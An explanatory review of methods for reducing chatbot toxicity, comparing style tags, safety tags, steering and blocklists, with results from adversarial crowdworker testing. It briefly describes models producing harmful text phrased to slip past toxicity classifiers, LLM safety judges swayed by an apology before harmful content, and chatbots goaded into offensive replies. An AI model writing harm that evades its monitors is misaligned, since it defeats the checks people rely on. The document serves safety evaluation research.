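A toxicity classifier may respond to tone more than to content, which would make a calm model score as safer than it is. It can also miss what a reply means in its conversation. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a person describes going to the park to take other people's belongings when they aren't looking. The untagged chatbot gives a friendly reply, saying that this "sounds like a lot of fun" and asking about pets.

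Their adversarial test, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, relies on human judges instead. Crowdworkers goaded the chatbots in conversations of 14 messages. After each reply, they estimated how many people would find it unsafe, choosing from almost nobody, under 10%, under half, or more. At first many workers simply swore at the chatbot. After receiving new advice to ask open questions about sensitive topics, the workers wrote fewer unsafe messages and got more unsafe replies.

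The researchers collected 5,784 conversations and set 180 aside as a fixed test, with 30 from each of six versions of the 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot. None of the six used style tags, so the provocations weren't tailored to the weaknesses of a calm or hostile model. To test a new model, the researchers show it part of a conversation and have it write the next message. According to Xu and colleagues' project page, judges rate only the last reply in each conversation, so each model's score rests on 180 replies.

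Three settings of the 400-million-parameter chatbot went through this test.

| Tag | Acceptable | Under 10% would object | Under half would object | More than half would object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 60.0% | 9.4% | 14.4% | 16.1% |
| None | 62.2% | 12.8% | 12.2% | 12.8% |
| Hostile | 21.1% | 19.4% | 18.9% | 40.6% |

The "calm" tag produced 108 acceptable replies, compared with 112 for the untagged baseline, and slightly more replies in the worst category, 29 against 23. The "hostile" tag produced only 38 acceptable replies, so tags could change behaviour in these conversations, but they didn't improve it.

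In one sample conversation, after some talk about football, the person asks how the chatbot feels about "the lesser competent folk". The calm model calls it a good question and says it has no real opinion and just enjoys watching the game. The untagged model remarks that it has no favourite team, which is equally harmless, so the "calm" tag doesn't make an exchange like this any safer. The hostile model swears and tells the person not to watch.

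Human judges didn't test the safe tag at either size, so we don't know whether they would prefer "calm" or "safe". They did test the gendered-word tag, and its advantage disappeared. They accepted 55.6% of replies with the tag and 55.0% of the untagged chatbot's, a difference of one reply in 180.

### What 180 replies can show

The share of acceptable replies was 2.2 percentage points lower with "calm" than with no tag, with a standard error of about 5.1 points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 12 points worse to 8 points better. If "calm" raised the share by five points, a test of this size would detect the improvement only about one time in six.

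Researchers usually want a test to have at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With 180 replies per model, the effect would have to be about 14 points, raising the acceptable share from 62% to 76%. Detecting a five-point gain would take roughly 1,400 conversations. Comparing the models' replies within each conversation would help, since some provocations are harder than others for every model. Even if that removed half of the random variation, the test could reliably detect only gains of around ten points or more.

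The test could still have detected a large benefit. On ordinary Reddit openings, "calm" had removed 76% of the flagged replies. If it had removed the same proportion of unacceptable replies here, the judges would have accepted about 91%, an obvious gain. The upper end of the confidence interval corresponds to removing only about a fifth. The test may have missed a modest benefit, but the large one from the automatic test did not carry over. On the same conversations, a separate safety classifier raised the larger chatbot's share of acceptable replies from 55.0% to as high as 94.4%.

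Disagreement among judges adds more noise. In *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021) describe how they labelled the wider collection. They counted a chatbot message as unsafe if the worker who prompted it thought at least half of people would object, or if at least half of everyone who rated it marked it unsafe. Agreement on whether a message was offensive was 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which they note is normal for offensive language.

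The live conversations provide rougher evidence. While crowdworkers were goading the chatbots, 34.0% of the calm model's 206 messages were offensive, against 89.5% of the hostile model's 181. The rate was 29.4% for the untagged 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot, and the version with the gendered-word tag was worse, at 40.1%. But Xu and colleagues warn against using these rates to compare models, because workers got better at the task with practice, which made the test harder for chatbots used later. The live collection also had no untagged 400-million-parameter chatbot, so "calm" has no proper baseline.

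The researchers called style control worth further study but their results so far "inconclusive" about its value compared with other methods. The 2021 version leaves out the style table, the human ratings of "calm" and "hostile", and the gendered-word experiment. It keeps the safe tag's results for the larger chatbot and the live-conversation rates for the two styles. It also adds a second human test, built from 180 Wikipedia comments, but reports no results for tagged models on it.

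### Related tests since 2020

No later study seems to have repeated the comparison using tags. Some have examined much the same question using other control methods, but their results differ.

The closest match is Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Toxic Degeneration with Empathetic Data*. They asked whether a model learns to avoid toxicity better from empathetic text than from text that is merely not toxic. Their method combines three language models during decoding: a base model, an "expert" trained on good text and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic text. Each model gives every possible next token a score, *z*, and the program turns the combined scores into probabilities:

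combined score = z(base) + 2 × [z(expert) − z(anti-expert)]

The researchers changed only the expert's training data, drawing all of it from 2.3 million lines of online comments that no annotator had called toxic. A classifier picked out lines showing three kinds of empathy. Emotional reactions express warmth or concern ("I feel really sad for you"), interpretations show understanding ("This must be terrifying"), and explorations ask about the other person's feelings ("Are you feeling alone right now?"). Random lines from the same collection served as the comparison because, like text marked with a safe tag, they were known only to be non-toxic.

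The system wrote 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more on Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier.

| Expert's training text | Lines | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorations | 7,500 | 9.9% | 74.9 |
| Interpretations | 7,500 | 14.9% | 52.4 |
| Random non-toxic lines | 7,500 | 16.8% | 53.6 |
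| Emotional reactions | 7,500 | 17.3% | 53.5 |
| All non-toxic lines | 2.3 million | 13.3% | 32.5 |

Explorations did much better than random non-toxic text, and also beat the full collection, which had 300 times as many lines. Warm text did no better than random text. These findings agree with the uneven results for Xu and colleagues' styles, where a pleasant name did not reliably predict safety. They also support the narrower claim that a well-chosen kind of text can teach a model more about avoiding toxicity than a general sample of acceptable text.

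Two people compared 100 pairs of continuations for Lahnala and colleagues and found the explorations model's text both less toxic and more fluent than that of the model trained on random lines. This is evidence against the worry, raised by the explorations model's high perplexity, that it was safe because it wrote badly. Its continuations were shorter than those of the full-data system, at 13.5 tokens against 17.3, but they were also less toxic at equal lengths, except for single-token continuations. It is less certain what the classifier picked out as explorations. It was trained on Reddit conversations between people seeking and giving support but was applied here to isolated lines, so it may have collected questions of all sorts.

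*CounterGeDi* (Saha, Singh and colleagues, 2022) studied counterspeech, meaning replies to hateful posts. This is closer to the adversarial test, since every reply answers something offensive. The study steered a chatbot with small helper models, each trained with a pair of tags for one attribute. A helper estimates whether a text has the attribute by comparing how probable the text is under each tag, and the program makes next tokens that raise this estimate more likely. One helper steered replies away from toxicity, and others steered them towards politeness or emotions such as joy and anger. A separate classifier then scored each reply from 0 to 1 for being non-toxic. The columns are three collections of hateful posts and replies.

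| Steering | CONAN | Reddit | Gab |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Against toxicity | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Joy and politeness | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Anger and politeness | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Joy, politeness and against toxicity | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Steering toward joy and politeness together matched steering directly against toxicity on two collections and beat it on the third. Replacing joy with anger removed the benefit on Reddit and Gab. The researchers had not tuned any of this to compare style with safety, and the toxicity helper was by far the weakest, scoring 0.60 at recognising its attribute on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.93 for politeness and 0.96 for joy. A better toxicity helper might have outperformed joy and politeness. Saha and colleagues also left toxicity out of their human ratings because the differences were so small.

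*Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing (2026)* tests style control in modern chat models, which already have safety training. It adds a steering vector for a chosen style to the model's activations. The edited models were given harmful requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training, and GPT-4 judged their answers. Models with a style edit stayed about as safe as the unedited model. A safety edit, which subtracted a vector representing successful jailbreaks, gave the lowest jailbreak success rate of all the versions tested. So the safety edit did better than the style edits when the model was under attack, whereas "calm" did better than "safe" on ordinary Reddit openings.

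## Why a style tag might work better than a safe tag

The labels for the "calm" tag had nothing to do with safety, yet a toxicity classifier flagged fewer replies under "calm" than under "safe". There are at least four possible explanations, and several could be true at once. The safe labels may contain too many errors, or the safe tag may carry too little information. The model may follow the safe tag only sometimes, or the classifier may miss toxicity in gently worded replies. No experiment has isolated any of these explanations.

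### Errors in the safe labels

A model that follows a safe tag perfectly will write the kind of text that the labelling classifier passed, including the unsafe text it passed by mistake. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 replies, 1,650 are unsafe, and the classifier catches 85% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones.

| | Tagged safe | Tagged unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies | 8,183 | 167 | 8,350 |
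| Unsafe replies | 248 | 1,402 | 1,650 |
| Total | 8,431 | 1,569 | 10,000 |

Of the 8,431 replies tagged safe, 248 (2.9%) are unsafe. A model can't get below this rate by learning the tag more thoroughly. If only 1% of the replies labelled "calm" are unsafe, a model that follows the calm tag perfectly will produce about a third as many unsafe replies, even though nobody checked the calm replies for safety. To match that, the safety classifier would have to catch 95% of unsafe replies instead of 85%.

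The invented error rates are fairly realistic. They give the classifier an F1 score of 87, a measure out of 100 that combines the share of unsafe replies it catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The main safety classifier that Xu and colleagues trained scored 85.0 on Wikipedia comments and 90.7 on a standard set of offensive remarks, but only 61.0 on their adversarial conversations. If the classifier in the example caught 60% of unsafe replies, 7.5% of the text tagged safe would be unsafe.

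Researchers could check this explanation without training a model. People would read a sample of training replies labelled "calm" and another labelled "safe", and count the unsafe replies in each. About 850 replies per label would usually be enough to distinguish an unsafe rate of 1% from one of 2.9%.

The best existing evidence comes from a chatbot that Xu and colleagues trained on filtered text. Its flag rate was 5.8%, close to the safe tag's. Label errors would produce this result, but it could have another cause. The filter also removed examples in which the other person's remark was offensive, so the model had little practice at answering such remarks. Xu and colleagues note that their models often copy from the input, and that a model trained on clean text might therefore repeat an insult.

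### How much information a tag carries

A tag that appears on a share *p* of the training text carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of information. The classifier flagged 16.5% of human replies on Reddit, so the safe tag would go on the other 83.5% and carry log₂(1/0.835) = 0.26 bits. If all 217 styles that Smith and colleagues used were equally common, each would carry log₂(217) = 7.8 bits. But some styles are much more common than others. "Knowledgeable" made up 17.5% of the labels in Wizard of Wikipedia, so it carries only 2.5 bits there.

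By Bayes' rule, a tag multiplies the probability of a reply by p(tag | context, reply) / p(tag | context), and the numerator is at most 1. If the context gives no hint of the tag, the safe tag, which has an overall probability of 0.835, can make a reply at most 1/0.835 = 1.2 times as likely. A tag for one of 217 equally common styles can make it up to 217 times as likely. Both can lower a reply's probability to zero. So a safe tag mostly removes replies and leaves the rest in their old proportions, while a style tag can also make a rare kind of reply common.

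The safe tag's low information content may make it harder to learn, though it doesn't by itself make the tag weak, since the tag only has to remove unsafe replies. Averaged over safe and unsafe replies, the pair of tags carries 0.65 bits per reply. For a 20-token reply, knowing the tag can therefore improve an ideal model's predictions by at most 0.03 bits per token on average. Smith and colleagues' style labels lowered perplexity from 9.93, for a model trained without tags, to 9.44, a gain of 0.07 bits per token. Ignoring the safe tag would thus worsen a model's predictions less than ignoring the style tag would.

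This might explain why the safe tag did so little for Xu and colleagues' larger chatbot. In ConvAI2, one of its fine-tuning datasets, 3.9% of human replies were flagged, and at that rate the two tags carry an average of 0.24 bits per reply. The explanation is weaker for the smaller chatbot, because its flag rates under "safe" and "unsafe" were very different, which shows that it had learned the distinction.

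Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, compared coarse and detailed tags based on the same label. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on educational web pages, each tagged with a quality score from a classifier. The score was rounded to 3, 4 or 5 for some models and given to one decimal place for others. On nine standard tests, the models averaged 46.6 with rounded scores and 47.3 with detailed ones, against 46.7 for ordinary training. With detailed scores, a model needed only 60 billion tokens of training to match the ordinary model trained on 100 billion.

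However, the number of bits can't fully explain the results even there. Tags that combined 24 topics with 24 formats gave 576 possible labels, or up to 9.2 bits, and left the average at 46.7. These tests also measured knowledge and reasoning without any tag in the prompt, so they didn't measure whether a model follows a tag. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found that the same topic and format tags were good for steering a model even though they didn't speed up its training.

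### Following the tag only partly

A model may write some replies as the tag requires and others as though there were no tag. If it follows the tag for a share *a* of its replies, then:

flag rate = *a* × (rate when following the tag) + (1 − *a*) × (rate without a tag)

Without a tag, the small chatbot's flag rate was 16.1%. The safe tag lowered it to 6.1%. If the rate is 2.9% when the model follows the tag, as in the invented case, then the model followed it in 76% of replies. The calm tag lowered the rate to 3.8%, which implies that the model followed it in 81% of replies if the rate is 1% when it does. But the observed rates alone don't show how often the model followed each tag, because the flag rate when it does is also unknown. The calm tag would also give 3.8% if the model always followed it and had learned it from text with a 3.8% flag rate.

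The filtered chatbot had no tag to ignore, so its flag rate of 5.8% is an estimate of the rate when a model follows the safe tag. On that estimate, the tagged model followed the safe tag for about 97% of replies, so partial obedience would explain very little. The 5.8% is too high if the filtered model did badly for another reason, such as its lack of practice with offensive remarks. Partial obedience is much more plausible for the larger chatbot, whose flag rate fell only from 10.0% to 8.0% with the safe tag. If following the tag would have given 3%, the model followed it for 29% of replies.

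An operator can compensate for partial obedience by strengthening the tag during decoding. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi run the model with and without the tag and combine the two sets of probabilities:

p(token) ∝ p(token | no tag) × [p(token | tag) / p(token | no tag)]^γ

At γ = 0 the tag has no effect, at γ = 1 it has its ordinary effect, and larger values exaggerate it. In one test, a model was given a tag for personal blogs about fashion and a sentence to continue about why Julius Caesar was assassinated. At γ = 1 the output gave the assassins' fear of his power as the reason, then moved on to Roman wardrobes. At γ = 2 the reason was his taste in makeup, and at γ = 4 it was his jewellery.

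If the problem is that the model only partly follows the safe tag, a larger γ should lower the tag's flag rate. Label errors complicate this test, because the result depends on whether the classifier's misses are random. If every unsafe reply in the invented case has the same 15% chance of getting a safe label, doubling the tag's strength squares that chance to about 2%, and the unsafe share falls from 2.9% to 0.5%. But if the classifier always misses certain kinds of reply, such as insults phrased as questions, those replies always carry the safe tag, and strengthening the tag won't remove them.

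### A classifier that responds to tone

The replies under "calm" may be no safer than those under "safe". Suppose that 6% of replies are unsafe under each tag, and that the scoring classifier wrongly flags 1% of safe replies. Suppose also that it catches 85% of unsafe replies with harsh wording but only half of those with gentle wording. If all the unsafe replies under "safe" are harsh and all those under "calm" are gentle, the classifier will flag 6.0% of replies under "safe" and 3.9% under "calm". These rates are close to the real ones, 6.1% and 3.8%, although the invented assumptions behind them make the two tags equally safe.

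Classifiers miss harm in mild language. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Amazon, with about five million queries. All five missed too much implicit hate speech, which demeans a group without slurs or open abuse. One example from the research literature presents a link between skin colour and human worth as if it were a statistical finding. In work described in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for writing harmful text that toxicity classifiers would pass, and the model learned to write many kinds of it.

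The classifiers available to Xu and colleagues had the same weakness. An earlier classifier from the family they used for scoring had an F1 score of 89.0 on ordinary offensive remarks, but 51.4 on remarks people wrote to fool a classifier.

A more direct test is to change the tone of a text without changing its content. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) did this in *Safer or Luckier?* with 11 language models acting as safety judges. They showed each judge two copies of an answer, one of which began with an apology. In their example, the apologetic copy says that a chatbot cannot respond to the request, then supplies the requested tweets promoting a conspiracy theory. The right verdict is a tie, but nine of the judges preferred the apologetic copy, by margins of 39 to 97 percentage points. One had almost no preference, and one preferred the copy without the apology by 49 points.

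The effect was smaller when the judges compared answers from two different models: adding an apology to one model's answers changed its win rate by at most 15 points. An apology is also a stronger cue than a calm tone, because models often apologise when they refuse. These judges also work differently from a 2020 toxicity classifier. The study shows that a measurement effect can be large, but not how large it was for "calm".

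Two other results from Xu and colleagues are consistent with a measurement effect. The safe tag beat "calm" when replies were scored with the word list, which ignores tone. Human judges, who can recognise a polite reply that agrees with something offensive, found no benefit from "calm" over no tag. But the conversations they judged were all provocations, which might have overridden a tag that works well in ordinary talk.

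The scoring classifier may also have improved the results of the tag for replies without gendered words. Hartmann and colleagues found that moderation services often rely on the names of groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. If Xu and colleagues' classifier also relied on words like "women", a chatbot that avoided those words would get fewer flags whatever else it said.

### Web addresses as tags

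Gao and colleagues lowered toxicity without safety labels by tagging each training document with its web address, such as en.wikipedia.org. Their method, MeCo ("metadata conditioning then cooldown"), omits the addresses during the cooldown, which is the last tenth of training. The model is trained to predict only the document, not the address before it.

In the toxicity test, an ordinary model and a MeCo model each wrote 4,096 short texts from scratch, then did the same with the web address en.wikipedia.org in front. Detoxify, a classifier trained on nearly two million online comments, scored the texts for toxicity. The address lowered the average score for both models, but more for the MeCo model. With the address, the MeCo model was several times less likely to write something toxic than the ordinary model was without it.

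Wikipedia supplied 0.256% of the training documents, so its address carries 8.6 bits of information, even more than a tag for one of 217 equally common styles. The label also avoids classifier errors because it records where the page came from. Wikipedia's editors remove abuse, so the tagged text is unusually clean. The result therefore fits both the label-error and information explanations, and doesn't show which is right.

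An address seems to help even when it has no meaning. When Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a random string, the model's average on ten standard tests stayed at 56.7. They suggest that the tags help by grouping related documents. The experiment didn't measure toxicity, but if the same holds there, the word "calm" matters only because it helps the operator find the right group of texts.

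An address could still steer the model after the cooldown. On a test of common-sense questions, the MeCo model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with a trivia site's address, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the toxicity result. Gao and colleagues didn't train a safe tag for comparison. The address also changes the subject of the text as well as its tone, and a chatbot can't avoid an argument by changing the subject. Writing from scratch probably favours the tag too, because there is no earlier text to weaken its effect. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, models trained with tags were worse than ordinary models at identifying the kind of text from a short prompt, but caught up when the prompt was longer. A conversation usually gives a model more text to work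 from. Detoxify was also trained on comments, and encyclopaedic prose may score low partly because it looks so unlike them.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi couldn't reproduce MeCo's improvement on standard tests, but they used different data and a different set of tests. They didn't repeat the toxicity experiment.

### "Relaxed" and "formal"

The "relaxed" tag did much worse than "safe", and on the word list it did even worse than no tag. Information alone therefore doesn't explain the success of "calm", since it should have made other specific styles do well too. Partial obedience can't explain the result for "relaxed" either, because a mixture of tagged and untagged replies can't have a higher rate than both. The replies that the style classifier labelled "relaxed" probably contained a lot of swearing. People may swear more when they are at ease, but that should also apply to "casual", which did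 far better.

The measurement effect doesn't easily explain the result for "formal". Formal language is seldom harsh, so a classifier that favours a mild tone should flag it less often, but "formal" had about the same flag rate as "safe". It is a weaker counterexample than "relaxed", though it showed no sign of the advantage that "calm" had. The measurement effect could still account for this result if the classifier responds to warmth rather than formality.

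Differences in the text behind each tag can explain both styles. The 16.5% flag rate for human replies is an average over every style on Reddit. Angry and cruel replies are flagged far more often than that, so many other styles must be flagged less often, and at least one of the 215 styles is probably cleaner than the text tagged safe. This seems the most likely explanation for "calm", with the measurement effect contributing somewhat. But until someone counts the unsafe replies in each style's training text, this explanation can fit almost any result after the fact.

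### An experiment to separate the explanations

A good experiment would train two versions of the same chatbot on the same Reddit conversations, one with safe and unsafe tags and the other with style tags. Researchers would then change one thing at a time and see whether the "calm" tag's advantage over the "safe" tag shrinks.

| Change | "Calm" loses its lead if the cause is |
|---|---|
| Careful human labels replace the classifier's safe labels | Label errors |
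| Each safe tag also names the subject, such as "safe, sport" | Too little information |
| The operator strengthens the safe tag during decoding | Partial obedience |
| Human judges score the replies | The measurement effect |

Adding a subject to the safe tag is a better test of whether information matters than replacing the tag with a detailed safety score. A high score would select text the classifier was especially sure about, so it would also reduce label errors. To avoid the same problem, the subjects would need similar shares of unsafe text. The effects of information and partial obedience would still be hard to separate, since a more informative tag may work better because the model follows it more often.

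Having people label a whole Reddit dataset would cost too much. Researchers could more cheaply add unsafe replies, labelled "calm", to the calm text until its unsafe share equals that of the text tagged "safe". If label errors explain why the "calm" tag works better, its advantage should then disappear. Each version of the dataset would need several training runs, because the tags' results differ by only a few percentage points.

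The human judges should see replies to ordinary openings, which Xu and colleagues tested only with automatic measures. If the true rates were 3.8% and 6.1%, about 1,400 replies per tag would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In a second test, based on Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's design, writers could reword each unsafe reply in a calm tone without changing what it says. The toxicity classifier would then score both versions to measure how much tone alone affects its flag rate.

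## Blocking words during generation

A tag can make an unwanted word less likely but can't rule it out. An operator who needs to rule it out can use a blocklist, a list of words or phrases that the decoding program may not produce. A blocklist needs no labels or training, and it works on any model whose next-token probabilities the operator can change.

Before choosing each token, the program sets the probability of every banned token to zero and scales up the others so that they add to 1 again. In beam search, it drops any partial reply that completes a banned phrase and keeps the next most probable one. Xu and colleagues already used this mechanism to stop their chatbot from repeating sequences of three tokens, so adding a list of offensive words was a small change.

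### One banned word

Suppose the list contains "idiot", and the model writes that word as two tokens, "id" and "iot". Banning the first token would also block every other word that the model starts with "id", perhaps including "idea" and "identity". *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with "catatonic", which a model may split into "cat" and "atonic".

The program can instead block only the token that would complete the banned word. The model can then still write "id", but after "an id" it needs another ending, and the result may be a word that fits badly or doesn't exist. In *Decoding-Level Taboo*, Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm such blocks can do. They gave models school mathematics problems and repeatedly blocked the two tokens the model rated most likely. Gemma 3 12B still solved 81% of the problems when they blocked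 tokens only at the starts of words, but just 1% when they blocked tokens only in the middle of words. A blocklist intervenes far less often, but blocking a word's last token always means blocking in the middle of a word.

The list must also cover "Idiot", "idiots", "idiotic" and "id1ot". A model can produce the same letters from different tokens, such as "idi" and "ot", so it is safer to check the finished text as well as the tokens. Paech and colleagues cite a study of machine translation in which models replaced banned words with slightly different spellings and closely related word forms.

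The ban also blocks harmless sentences. The chatbot can no longer name Dostoevsky's novel *The Idiot*, or tell an unhappy user "you're not an idiot". Some words, such as the programming keyword "return", have no substitute, so almost every program failed when Kamijo and colleagues blocked the preferred token at the start of each word in a programming test.

### A word scan in place of a classifier

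A blocklist is the limiting case of the identity from Bayes' rule in which a word scan scores each reply 0 or 1. Applying the identity to whole replies removes the banned ones and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. Blocking one token at a time gives a different distribution over replies.

The earlier example of the borrowed tools shows the difference. The insult now has two possible endings, and the list bans "idiot". As before, the numbers are invented.

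| Reply | No ban | Identity applied to whole replies | Blocking token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Brothers do that." | 50% | 62% | 50% |
| "Maybe ask for them back this weekend." | 30% | 37% | 30% |
| "Your brother is a thief and an idiot." | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| "Your brother is a thief and an embarrassment." | 1% | 1% | 20% |

If the program draws tokens at random, it still starts with "Your" 20% of the time, because nothing in "Your brother is a thief and an" is on the list. By the time the ban applies, the only permitted ending is another insult. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states the general rule that, to match the identity, a program must weight each possible next token by the probability that the model will then complete a permitted text. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (2024) notes that computing this probability exactly is intractable even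 for simple constraints, such as requiring a sentence to end with "dog". If few replies contain a banned word, an operator can get the right proportions more simply by generating complete replies and discarding any that break the rule.

Beam search causes less of this distortion because it compares whole replies. In the example, it would choose "Brothers do that" with or without the ban. But if the conversation turns abusive, the probabilities might become 4% and 1% for the two harmless replies, 90% for "idiot" and 5% for "embarrassment". With "idiot" banned, beam search would pick "embarrassment". Even the exact identity would produce an insult half the time, because the word scan counts "embarrassment" as acceptable.

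### Blocking words in a chatbot

Xu and colleagues tested beam blocking on their 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot with two lists of offensive words, one from their own dialogue software, ParlAI, and one from Carnegie Mellon University. They also tried a list of gendered words. The last column of the table shows how much the chatbot's words overlap with a human's reply to the same polite message, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table also includes the tagged versions for comparison.

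| Version | Reddit, classifier | Reddit, word list | Polite chats, classifier | Overlap with human reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 10.0% | 1.7% | 1.8% | 0.182 |
| ParlAI list blocked | 9.1% | 0% | 1.8% | 0.181 |
| Carnegie Mellon list blocked | 7.9% | 0% | 1.7% | 0.181 |
| Gendered words blocked | 9.4% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.184 |
| Safe tag | 8.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.185 |
| "No gendered words" tag | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.7% | – |

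Blocking barely reduced overlap, but it also did little for safety. Only 1.7% of the chatbot's replies had contained a word from the ParlAI list, so at least 8.3% were flagged for something else. Blocking the list could therefore hardly lower the flag rate by more than 1.7 points, and the actual drop was 0.9 points. If the classifier had flagged every reply with a listed word, about half of those replies were still flagged as offensive after the word was blocked. Xu and colleagues concluded that the chatbot could still make unsafe replies using only permitted words, and they dropped the method without testing it with human judges.

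The Carnegie Mellon list did about as well as the safe tag on Reddit openings. On polite chats, the tag removed most of the flagged replies, while the lists removed almost none, presumably because the few offensive replies there didn't contain swear words.

The rows on gendered words compare a tag and a list aimed at the same kind of word. Blocking gendered words lowered the flag rate on Reddit from 10.0% to 9.4%, while the tag lowered it to 5.3%, even though some replies generated with the tag still contained gendered words. The difference between the two methods is about five standard errors. A ban makes the model replace "she" with another word in much the same reply, whereas the tag affects the reply from its first token, so it can lead to a different kind of reply.

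If the scoring classifier simply reacted to words like "women", which was the earlier worry, blocking those words should have helped about as much as the tag did. It helped less, so the classifier's reaction to those words probably explains only a small part of the tag's success, assuming the two experiments used similar word lists.

### Six methods on the same prompts

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) compared a word filter with a tag and several other methods on a much larger scale. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and used the first half as a prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts were toxic, meaning the classifier Perspective scored them at least 0.5. The smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt.

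The word filter gave zero probability to any token that would complete a word on a public list of profanity and slurs. For the tag, the researchers marked about 150,000 randomly chosen documents as toxic or nontoxic, trained GPT-2 further on them, and then put the nontoxic tag before each prompt. They also trained another copy of GPT-2 further, without tags, on a similar number of documents from the least toxic 2% of the collection. For "vocabulary shifting", they learned how strongly each token is associated with toxicity and raised the scores of nontoxic tokens during decoding. They also ran PPLM, which steers a model by changing its activations.

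The table gives the chance of at least one toxic continuation.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Nontoxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unaltered | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Nontoxic tag | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Word filter | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Further training on nontoxic text | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| PPLM (10 continuations) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

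The word filter beat the tag by three points on toxic prompts. With this many prompts, the difference is unlikely to be chance, but both methods did poorly. The filter's poor result is more surprising because Perspective relies heavily on swear words, so a method that removes them should have had an advantage.

PPLM's figures aren't directly comparable, because Gehman and colleagues had the computing power to generate only 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25, and more attempts give more chances of a toxic one. If every toxic prompt were equally risky, a rate of 0.49 in 10 attempts would become 1 − 0.51^2.5 = 0.81 in 25. Because prompts vary in risk, the true figure for 25 lies somewhere between 0.49 and 0.81. This range is too wide to show whether PPLM did better than further training. PPLM also used a larger GPT-2, though the two sizes were about equally toxic without steering. It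 took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for ordinary GPT-2.

The tag in this comparison was weak. Only about 2% of the documents in the collection were toxic by the 0.5 cut-off. If the researchers used that cut-off for their tags, the nontoxic tag carried about 0.03 bits of information, far less than the 0.26 bits of a safe tag on Reddit, and the model had only around 3,000 toxic documents to contrast with the rest. The further training used the cleanest 2% of documents. A tag on those documents would carry 5.6 bits and make the comparison fairer, but Gehman and colleagues didn't train one.

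The prompt can also weaken a tag's effect. Gehman and colleagues tested CTRL, a model by Keskar and colleagues, with its tags for general web text and for Wikipedia. With no prompt, the Wikipedia tag gave clearly less toxic text than the web tag. With toxic prompts, the chance of a toxic continuation was 0.82 under the Wikipedia tag and 0.85 under the web tag.

For 327 prompts, every model wrote at least one continuation that Perspective scored at 0.9 or higher for toxicity, whichever method was used. Many of these prompts were already toxic, while others ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase like "full of", which leads naturally to a swear word. A filter can block the most obvious word after "full of", but the reader will still expect an insult.

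### Going back and trying again

Paech and colleagues built the Antislop Sampler, a blocklist program that avoids the problem with word pieces. It targets clichés rather than toxicity. In stories by Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often as in human writing, and other models overused other words. The program lets the model write normally and checks the text after each token. If a banned phrase appears in full, the program goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability, and samples again. Banning "catatonic" therefore leaves "cat" available until the model has written the whole banned word. The list can also contain patterns, such as "it's not X, it's Y".

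The operator chooses how strict the ban is with a strength *s* between 0 and 1:

new probability = old probability × 10^(−10*s*)

At *s* = 1 this is effectively a full ban. At lower values it is a soft ban, equivalent to a word scan that returns a small number instead of 0. In the paper's example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving while "tapestry" is on the list with *s* = 0.2. At one point the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", 0.0005. The ban lowers "Tapestry" to 0.0099. The program also discards any candidate less than a tenth as probable as the leading one, which rules out "Mural", so the model still writes "Tapestry".

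The researchers compared the Antislop Sampler with ordinary token banning on 1,000 writing prompts, using lists of 2,000 to 8,000 phrases. GPT-5 scored writing quality out of 100. Unaltered Gemma scored 67.8, but token banning with 8,000 phrases lowered the score to 28 and made the text repetitive, misspelled and incoherent. The Antislop Sampler removed every banned phrase and scored slightly above the unaltered model. No human raters checked these scores.

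The sampler's main drawback is that it slows generation, since the model has to rewrite part of its text each time the sampler goes back. Banning 1,000 phrases reduced tokens per second by 69%, and banning 8,000 reduced them by 96%. Paech and colleagues therefore also used the sampler's corrections as training data. At each point where the sampler had gone back, they trained the model to prefer the acceptable alternatives to the first token of the banned phrase, while keeping its other scores close to their old values. With 4,000 banned phrases, the trained model used them 90% less often and scored 67.3 for quality. It runs at normal speed but is no longer guaranteed to avoid the banned phrases.

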